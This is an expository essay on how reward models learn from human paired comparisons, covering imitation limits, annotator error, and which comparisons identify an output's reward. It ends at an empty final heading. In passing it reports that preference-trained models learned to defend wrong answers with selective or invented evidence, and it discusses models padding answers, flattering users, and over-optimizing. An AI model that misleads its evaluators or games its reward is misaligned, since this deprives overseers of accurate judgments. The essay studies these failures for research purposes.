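# Choosing human comparisons that let a reward model recognize outputs better than any demonstration

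## Reward models, demonstrations and paired comparisons

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that gives each output of an AI system a score meant to track how good people find it. Developers usually fit the function to paired comparisons, in which a person looks at two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs on people's choices between stretches of Atari play. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT.

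RLHF is now one part of post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers also fine-tune models on worked examples and train them with rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Human comparisons matter most where no program can check the answer, such as when a user wants a clear explanation or sound advice.

People can also convey what they want through a demonstration, which is an output or course of action given as an example to imitate. Demonstrations are useful, but they are limited by the skill of the people who supply them. To go further, a developer needs a reward model that correctly scores an output that is better than the best demonstration. There may be no such output to show people when the comparisons are collected, in which case the developer has to decide which pairs they should compare without one.

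### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

When a language model is trained to imitate a demonstration, training raises the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) after the ones before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, describes this as copying the expert's path without learning why the path was good. On that account, imitation can teach a model whatever people can demonstrate, but not what they can judge and are unable to demonstrate.

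*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this limit. Suppose an expert picked at random from a group supplies the output for each input in the training data. A learner that has unlimited data and matches it exactly will give each output the average of the probabilities the experts gave it. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the learner's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards and can't exceed that of the best expert. For example, if three experts have expected rewards of 2, 3 and 4, the learner's is 3.

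*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) tested behavioral cloning, which trains a program to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation, on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The clone outscored the best demonstration in only one of the nine tasks, the game Q*bert, where it averaged 1,014 points against 850, with a standard deviation of 721. In Breakout the demonstrations averaged 34.5 points and the best scored 59, while the clone averaged 29.75. In Enduro the demonstrations averaged 85.5 and the best scored 134, while the clone averaged 83.4.

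The limit has exceptions. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on the games of players below a chosen rating. The models stayed within the limit when moves were sampled in proportion to the learned probabilities. At a lower sampling temperature, which concentrates choice on the most probable move, models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. The low temperature works like a majority vote, removing blunders that different players make in different positions. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating even at a low temperature, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

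Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, sort such gains into three types, which they test with simulated experts who write about invented facts:

- Denoising is the majority vote just described. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and erred independently, the trained model answered more than 80% of queries correctly.
- Selection occurs when experts write mostly about what they know, so that the model follows the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on codes.
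- Generalization occurs when the model combines facts that no single expert held together.

All three depend on material that some demonstrator supplied. The vote helps only if the right answer is already the most common one, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the demonstrators share. Imitation can therefore exceed each individual demonstrator, but unlike paired comparisons, it gives no one a chance to say that an unfamiliar output is better.

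### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strength of players, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. The model assumes that each output has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

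P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, people prefer A about 73% of the time. The same is true if the rewards are 12 and 11, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot measure an absolute level of quality. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison may not be a good answer, since both answers may be wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one ordering underlies all the choices. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case where this fails, because each option beats one rival and loses to the other, which no list of scores can reproduce. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, each with its own preference probability, and the model reduces these to nine independent numbers. This greatly simplifies human taste, but it allows a modest number of comparisons to support conclusions about pairs that nobody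 has compared.

In a tournament, each player has a separate rating, and the results give no information about a player who has never played. A reward model instead uses one function to compute the reward for every output from its feature vector, the list of numbers that represents the output in the model. In the standard design for language models, a network processes the question and answer, and a final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Because the same function applies to every output, the model can score an output that appeared in no comparison, though the score may be wrong.

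Fitting works by minimizing a logistic loss. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person made:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen output one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen output one unit below. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

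Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for many later projects. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine model outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.6 and an 84% chance that any one labeler picks the output with the higher reward.

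The loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted them to make the demonstrations average zero. A positive score then marks an output as better than the average demonstration. But the labelers had compared model outputs with one another, so the demonstrations' scores are predictions, and so is the gap between a demonstration and any better output.

### An example with two features

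To illustrate the difficulty, suppose each output has two features, correctness and polish, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. People have supplied three demonstrations, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), in which the two features rise together. A new output, (4,1), is more correct than any demonstration but no more polished than the worst. The true weights are 1 for correctness and 0.25 for polish, but the developer does not know this. A rival set of weights assigns 0.25 to correctness and 1 to polish.

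| Output (correctness, polish) | Reward under the true weights (1, 0.25) | Reward under the rival weights (0.25, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (1,1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Demonstration (2,2) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Demonstration (3,3) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| New output (4,1) | 4.25 | 2 |

Each demonstration gets the same reward under both sets of weights, but the new output does not. The developer needs to know the target contrast, which is the reward of the new output minus that of the best demonstration. Under the true weights it is 0.5, so people would prefer the new output about 62% of the time. Under the rival weights it is −1.75, which corresponds to about 15%. A reward model with the rival weights would predict every comparison among the demonstrations as well as one with the true weights, but it would rank the best available output below the second demonstration.

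### Training a policy for reward

Once a reward model exists, developers use it to train the policy, meaning the system that produces the outputs. They do not simply maximize the score. They begin with a reference policy, usually a language model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and subtract a penalty for departing from it:

objective = average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference policy)

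The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for an output to the reference policy's, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

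The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, suppose the reference policy produces each demonstration 33% of the time and the new output 1% of the time, and the reward model has the true weights. The trained policy then produces the new output 3.5% of the time with β at 1, 18% with β at 0.25, and 82% with β at 0.1. With the rival weights and β at 0.1, the new output's probability falls below one in a billion. Under a heavy penalty, even an accurate score therefore raises a rare output's probability only a little, but lightening the penalty also increases the effect of errors in the score. An output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

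Ouyang and colleagues found that, about 73% of the time, labelers preferred the outputs of their largest fully trained model to those of a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. Training on comparisons clearly improved the outputs beyond what imitation had achieved. But the result compares two models, and does not show that either surpassed the people who wrote the demonstrations.

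Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly with the logistic loss, without a separate reward model. Its reward for an output is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that output to the reference policy's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO leads to the same best policy as the two-stage procedure.

One argument for training a reward model separately from the policy comes from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). It proposes that when checking a solution is easier than finding one, as is often the case, a reward model can be a simpler function than the policy it guides and so need fewer examples. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that implicit reward models, such as the one inside a DPO policy, often underperform explicit ones, but it rejects the explanation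 that this is because the policy must also learn to generate. In its experiments, implicit reward models learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, without being able to produce them. The hypothesis about simpler functions may still be right, but it does not explain why implicit reward models underperform.

### Three meanings of "better than the demonstrations"

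Brown and colleagues formally distinguish two senses in which a system can outperform its demonstrations. A policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected reward exceeds the average reward of the demonstrations. It extrapolates beyond the best demonstration if its expected reward exceeds the highest reward among them. In the example, the average is 2.5 and the highest is 3.75. A policy that always repeats (3,3) exceeds the average without producing anything new.

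A system can beat every demonstration without producing an unfamiliar kind of output. For example, the output (4,4) has a reward of 5, higher than any demonstration, but it lies on the same line as the demonstrations. The true and rival weights both give it that reward, so even a developer using the rival weights would score it correctly.

The output (4,1) is better than the best demonstration, and it also has a combination of features that no demonstration has. An unfamiliar combination doesn't in itself make an output better. The output (1,4) is just as unfamiliar, but its true reward is only 2, although the rival weights would give it 4.25. To recognize an output that is both better than the best demonstration and unlike all of them, a reward model must get the trade-off between the features right, and the demonstrations never test that trade-off.

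In their chess experiments, Zhang and colleagues count a model as transcending its experts when its average reward exceeds that of the best individual expert. A model can do this by avoiding blunders, even if many of the players would also have chosen each of its moves. The generalization experiments of Abreu and colleagues come closer to showing a difference in kind between the model and its experts, because no expert could have given the combined answer, although experts had supplied each of its parts.

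### The argument from comparisons to better outputs

The argument for using reward models to go beyond demonstrations is that people's comparisons can train a model to score outputs, and those scores can then guide a system to outputs nobody has demonstrated. This argument depends on five premises, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

1. People can judge which of two outputs is better, including outputs they could not have produced. Lambert holds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and treats this as a core reason why preference data works. The premise fails in the example if polish dazzles the judges. Their choices would then follow the rival weights, and further comparisons would only confirm the error.

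2. The compared pairs fix the target contrast. In statistical terms the contrast must be identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons of the kinds collected would determine it. Comparisons among the three demonstrations do not achieve this, because two sets of weights fit them equally well. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study the choice of pairs for DPO, and they assume at the outset that the available pairs reach every direction in which the policy's parameters could vary. The assumption is reasonable for a theory of efficient labeling. For an output unlike anything in the candidate pool, it is the point in doubt.

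3. There are enough well-placed comparisons to estimate the contrast. Labels are noisy, and a contrast that is identifiable in principle may remain uncertain in practice. Han and colleagues note that generating more outputs is cheap while human labels are expensive, and they propose to generate a large pool and label only the most informative pairs. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the quality of the final policy through a single matrix, which measures how precisely the comparisons determine each direction in the parameters.

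4. The learned relation between features and reward holds outside the data. Correctness might matter less once it is high, or a new kind of output might have a quality that no feature captures. Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for beating the average demonstration, and it shows how much this premise asks. The gap between the best possible policy and the demonstrations must exceed the sum of two terms. One measures how far the trained policy's behavior departs from that of the best policy. The other is the largest error of the reward model in any situation, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99 the multiplier is 200. The largest error counts even if it occurs in a situation that no demonstration visits.

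5. Training on the score finds good outputs and not errors in the score. Optimization seeks out whatever scores highly, for whatever reason. If labelers have tended to choose longer answers, a policy can raise its score by padding. Over-optimization is the result of pushing this too far: the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits the damage, but it applies equally to a padded answer and to a better one, if the reference policy would rarely have produced either.

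## Whether people can judge outputs they could not produce

The argument for going beyond demonstrations assumes that people can tell which of two outputs is better even when they could have produced neither. Early experiments with learned rewards supported this assumption. Later measurements show that it holds well for some kinds of output and poorly for others, and that people make some of the same mistakes, which extra labels don't remove.

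### The early evidence

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a demonstration or a formula for the reward. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that looked closer to a backflip. As the robot trained on the reward learned from these choices, its new attempts supplied the next clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

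Steering a robot's joints through a backflip would be very hard, but anyone can see whether it lands upright, because a clip shows everything that matters. When the same method of training on human comparisons of clips was applied to the Atari game Q*bert, the program never beat the first level. The researchers suggest this is because short clips of that game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the summaries of a small model trained on comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. For a larger model trained on comparisons, the figure was about 65% after the researchers corrected for summary length. But a Reddit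 user's summary of their own post is a modest standard, and many of the labelers could perhaps have written a better one. On a set of news articles, labelers even preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web before answering questions. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people who used the same text-based browser as the model and followed similar instructions, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications, so some of the preferred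 answers may have contained errors that nobody noticed.

A more recent experiment used the demonstrators as judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of creative-writing programs to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. The writers then compared their peers' passages with AI passages, without knowing which were which. They strongly preferred the human passages when the AI had received only instructions and a few examples. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the writers preferred its passages, with estimated win rates of 58% for writing quality and 74% for fidelity to the author's style. The same judges had rejected the first kind of AI text, so fluency alone doesn't explain their choice. This is good evidence that skilled writers can recognize work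 they prefer to their peers' best efforts, at least in passages of up to 450 words, which a reader can take in whole.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 US adults to solve three school-level math problems each and to grade nine worked solutions to other problems. The participants solved 80.8% of their problems. They graded flawless solutions correctly 83.1% of the time, and solutions with bad reasoning and a wrong answer 80.3% of the time. When bad reasoning came with the right answer, their accuracy fell to 74.5%. When the flaw was a missing step, they did little better than chance.

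Grading was faster than solving, but it was not more accurate. The percentages also overstate the graders' skill relative to the solvers', since a guess about whether a solution is sound will be right about half the time, whereas a guess at the answer to a math problem will almost always be wrong. The experiment therefore supports a weaker premise, that judgments take less time to collect than demonstrations. It also used problems that most participants could solve. People who can't solve a problem may well grade it worse, because they have no answer of their own to check a solution against.

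### Random error and systematic error

A judge makes a random error when they pick the worse output by chance and might pick the better one if asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people choose, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

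If every pair were equally hard and the errors independent, a rate of 68% would mean each choice matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time. A majority of three such choices would match it 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for this variation, which averages out with enough comparisons. Slips of attention are a little different because they occur even when one output is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this allowance, an output that is vastly better but loses 5% of its comparisons would appear to lead by only 2.9 units of reward.

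Systematic error is a mistake that judges share, or that one judge repeats. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave engineering and computer science students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students usually wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another's (0.63) and with whether the program passed the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). Adding more students would make the overall verdict steadier, but much of what it measured would still be success on easy tests.

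In the example with two features, the true reward gives 1 for each unit of correctness and 0.25 for each unit of polish. Suppose that judges make this kind of error and credit polish with 1 as well. Half of the developer's comparisons are between outputs that differ only by one unit of correctness, and the other half are between outputs that differ only by one unit of polish. The judges pick the more correct output 73% of the time, as the true reward implies. They also pick the more polished output 73% of the time, although the true reward implies 56%. The reward model's fitted weights for correctness and polish therefore both approach 1.

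The new output (4,1) has one more unit of correctness and two fewer units of polish than the best demonstration (3,3), so the target contrast is the weight on correctness minus twice the weight on polish. Its true value is 0.5, but with these judges the estimate approaches −1. The table gives the expected estimate with one standard error on either side.

| Comparisons of each kind | Judges who value polish correctly | Judges who overvalue polish |
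|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 ± 0.46 | −1 ± 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 ± 0.05 | −1 ± 0.05 |

When judges consistently make the same mistake, collecting more comparisons makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Testing the reward model on further choices by the same judges would not expose the mistake, because the model would predict those choices well.

### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who compare the same outputs typically agree on between two thirds and four fifths of pairs. Agreement was about 73% in Ouyang and colleagues' study and nearly 80% on 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025). In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to produce legal work at three levels of quality and asked 51 practicing lawyers to compare the results. A lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers generally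 read different versions of the work.

Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement by training their labelers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This training teaches labelers the researchers' standard, including any mistakes in it.

The choice of annotators also affects the labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had labeled every pair. On the pairs where both members of each group agreed, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on about half the pairs. The groups differed about as often when one of the two models was much better overall as when the models were evenly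 matched, so they did not disagree mainly over close calls.

Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the disagreement canceled out in the averages. Jha conjectures that it would not cancel out in a reward model, which learns from individual labels, but did not train one. The outcome probably depends on what the groups disagree about. Differences unrelated to any feature of the outputs act like random error. But if experts care more about correctness and crowdworkers more about polish, the weights the reward model learns will depend on whom the developer hired.

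Expertise makes a much larger difference in some fields than in others. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the quality of passages by people and by AI working from instructions. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers also tended to prefer the AI passages that the writers had rejected. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a domain expert agreed with the majority of lay annotators on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the lay annotators were unanimous. The annotators were classifying comments rather than comparing their quality, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

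### Length, confidence and flattery

Length is the best-measured influence on people's choices. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, lawyers chose the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, but those outputs also tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker output in 300 comparisons to make it the longer one, then asked lawyers to judge again. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original preference beyond chance. Some of this may not be bias, because a legal memo that covers more edge cases will be longer and may well be better. Fitting a reward model to the original choices could not separate a bias toward length from a preference for more thorough work.

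Confident arguments can mislead people too, though the evidence on how often preference training produces such arguments is disputed. Wen and colleagues compared human judges' error rates before and after training the models for reward. On questions about long stories, with three minutes per question, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the reward model was trained on general preference data. On programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Judges also became more confident in their wrong verdicts. Some of the trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

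A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions a model could gain reward by sounding convincing but not by being right. When the critics repeated one experiment with the full stories, a newer model and other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues' error rates remain useful as a measure of how people in a hurry fare against persuasive wrong answers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training creates such answers.

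People also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers from an AI that affirmed their views 9% higher in quality than answers from one that did not. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

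The effect appears to be smaller and less uniform in actual preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found in three datasets that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A developer therefore can't correct for flattery by subtracting the same amount everywhere.

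Reward models can add their own errors. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they favored vague and jargon-heavy answers much more than people did, while their preference for agreeable answers was about as strong as people's. Better judges would help reduce the preference for agreement, but the preference for jargon must have another source in the data or the fitting.

### When no single scale exists

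The example has so far assumed a true reward from which judges depart, but sometimes judges simply want different things. Suppose half of them hold the true weights from the example and half hold the rival weights, under which polish counts for more than correctness. The first group prefers the new output to the best demonstration 62% of the time and the second group 15% of the time, so the combined rate is about 38%. If four fifths of the judges came from the first group, the rate would be 53% and the new output would come out ahead, but no amount of labeling can determine which mixture is right.

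Experts can disagree on principle, and mixing opposed preferences can teach a reward model something neither side believes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

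Majority preferences can also form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies a result from voting theory, the Condorcet paradox, to reward models. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences.

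A Bradley-Terry model will still produce scores from these labelers' choices, but the scores will depend on which pairs they compared. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the answers receive equal scores. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the scores imply that A beats C 80% of the time, although the labelers would prefer A only a third of the time. A developer who never collects comparisons of A with C would not see the error.

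A single person's choices can run in a circle if a different quality stands out in each pair. For example, someone might choose A over B because it is more truthful, B over C because it follows instructions better, and C over A because it is more helpful. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built artificial data this way and trained a model that learned the circular choices almost perfectly. Such a model can predict what people will choose, but it can't determine which of the three answers is best. For outputs that form a circle, "better than the best demonstration" has no fixed meaning until someone decides which quality or whose ranking should count.

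### Helping people judge

One way to improve judgments is to give people evidence to check. WebGPT had to quote the web pages that supported its answers, so labelers could judge whether a source backed a claim without researching the claim themselves. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes labels more accurate and less noisy. They also warn that it encourages a model to choose references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

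Written critiques can point a judge to a flaw they would have missed, but there is little evidence that they improve judgments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of reviewers and authors at a large AI conference about AI-written reviews. Some said the AI had caught technical errors that human reviewers overlooked, and others said it had misread papers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and then rated the paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the paper more clearly, or it may have anchored them all to one opinion. If it anchored them, it replaced random error with systematic error, and their closer agreement would look like an improvement.

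Another approach is to split a judgment into parts. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the lawyers score some outputs against rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria. The rubric scores favored the output of higher intended quality 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 66.9% for whole comparisons. Scoring with rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per output against 1.9 minutes per comparison. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, the better and worse outputs scored the same. Different rubrics might have done better, and output length probably explains some of the success of whole comparisons.

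Splitting seems to limit the influence of presentation. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who went sentence by sentence agreed about equally often with annotations by a person and by an AI. When they chose between the two sets of annotations, 43.9% preferred the AI's and 23.4% the person's, which the researchers attribute to style and structure. Splitting therefore suits tasks where polish is likely to mislead, provided that someone can list in advance most of what makes an output good, because a rubric will miss qualities that experts recognize but can't list.

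Hiring experts helps when their training has given them a shared standard, as it had for the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. It helps less in fields like mental health, where experts disagree. Length largely predicted even the experienced lawyers' choices, and may have swayed them. Experts are also expensive, so a developer may want to save them for the comparisons that ordinary labelers are likely to get wrong.

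### The pairs people judge reliably

The simplest remedy is to keep only the pairs that people judge consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this by testing reward models only on pairs where someone had called one answer much better. This makes the labels cleaner, but it changes which questions the data can be used to answer. People are likely to judge best when the gap is wide, when they have time to check what matters, and when the outputs are similar in length and style. An output that improves on the best demonstration may be only slightly better, take hours to verify, and look unlike anything the judges have seen.

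In the example, judges who overvalue polish can still compare (4,1) with (3,1) correctly, because the two are equally polished. When they compare (4,1) with the best demonstration, (3,3), they prefer the new output only 27% of the time, although the true rewards imply 62%. Asking these judges to repeat the comparison will not correct the error. The equally polished pair gives the right weight for correctness but no information about polish, and the new output is better only if a unit of polish is worth less than half a unit of correctness. The developer would have to get the value of polish from judges who are less impressed by it, then combine the results from the separate pairs to infer how (4,1) compares with (3,3).

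## What a set of comparisons can identify

A developer can sometimes use people's judgments of some pairs of outputs to work out how they would judge a pair that nobody has compared. Whether this is possible depends on which pairs people compare. A quantity is identifiable from a set of comparisons unless two reward functions give it different values but produce the same choice probabilities for every compared pair. More labels on the same pairs can't tell two such functions apart, because even the exact probabilities would fit both.

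The developer needs to identify only the difference in reward between the new output and the best demonstration, not the whole reward function. Comparisons may identify this difference even when they can't identify each reward separately.

### Constants that never show in comparisons

Choices in the Bradley-Terry model depend only on differences between rewards, so comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, and statisticians choose a zero point by convention. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the rewards sum to zero, while Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, fix the value of one option. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), any weighted sum of the rewards can be set to zero, unless the weights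 add up to zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose such a convention when they shifted their scores to make the demonstrations average zero, which doesn't change the gap between a demonstration and any other output.

Labelers of language-model outputs usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the developer can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing any comparison. This caused a problem in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which combined several reward models by taking the median or lowest score for each answer. If one model scores two answers 5 and 7 and another scores them 1 and 0, the lowest score for each answer comes from the second model, and the first model's preference has no effect. The paper set the constants by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

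The free constants do no harm when a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty. As Han and colleagues note, a prompt's constant multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to find the prompts that a model answers worst. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

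Adding a constant to the reward for each step can also do harm when tasks differ in length. In an example from *Parenting* (2019), a program gains 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for an irreversible side effect. People compare recordings of equal length, so subtracting 1 from the reward for every step lowers both totals equally and changes no comparison. But the safe route takes more steps than the unsafe one, so its shifted rewards total −6, while those of the unsafe route total −5. A program trained on these rewards would cause the side effect. Comparing recordings of different lengths would expose the shift.

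### Outputs without features

Suppose outputs have no features, so each has a separate reward. People's choices between A and B then determine the gap between those two rewards, and the developer can add the gaps along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 62% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 0.5. A therefore leads C by 1.5, which implies that people would prefer A to C 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

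Comparisons can rank two outputs only if a chain of comparisons connects them. The comparison graph has a point for each output and a line between any two that people compared. If the graph falls into separate pieces, adding a constant to every reward in one piece doesn't change the probability of any choice. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that no amount of data will then rank an output in one piece against an output in another. Preference data for language models usually has at least one piece for each prompt, and if labelers see only two answers per prompt, every piece is a single pair.

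A connected graph makes the rewards identifiable up to one constant, but the results may still not yield a finite estimate. If people compare A with B ten times and choose A every time, the model fits better as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite gap fits best. In 1957 Lester Ford Jr. proved that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, however one divides the outputs into two groups, some output in each group has beaten an output in the other.

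Ford's condition depends on the results of the comparisons, whereas connectedness depends only on which pairs people compared. If the graph is connected, more labels on the same pairs will eventually satisfy Ford's condition, because in the Bradley-Terry model even a much worse output sometimes wins. Connecting a disconnected graph requires comparing new pairs. Most reward-model datasets have one label per pair, and *ResponseRank* notes that a model fitted to such labels could in theory push the gaps toward infinity. It says the smoothness of neural networks helps keep them finite.

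An output that nobody has compared is an isolated point in the graph. Its reward could be any number, so comparisons of other outputs can't show whether it beats the best demonstration. A developer can score it only through features it shares with outputs people have compared.

### The rule for linear rewards

Suppose now that the reward of an output is a weighted sum of its features. If φ(A) is the feature vector of A and w is the list of weights, then

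r(A) − r(B) = w · (φ(A) − φ(B))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Comparing A with B therefore provides information about the weights only along one direction, the difference between the two feature vectors.

A contrast is identifiable exactly when its feature difference is a linear combination of the compared feature differences. If it is, applying the same coefficients to the known reward gaps gives the contrast. Otherwise, some direction is perpendicular to every compared difference but not to the contrast's feature difference. Moving the weights along that direction can give the contrast any value without changing any predicted choice.

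Connectedness is a special case of this rule. If each output has its own feature, equal to 1 for that output and 0 for all others, then the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The rule also accounts for each prompt's constant. A feature such as question difficulty is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of comparisons within that prompt and its weight stays unknown.

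Han and colleagues use the same construction to define which directions their method can learn. They warn that a pool of near-duplicate answers can make some directions impossible to learn, no matter how many labels people supply. Since the rule depends only on feature vectors, a developer can apply it before paying for labels if they can roughly describe the features a better output might have.

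### Two poor outputs that settle the example

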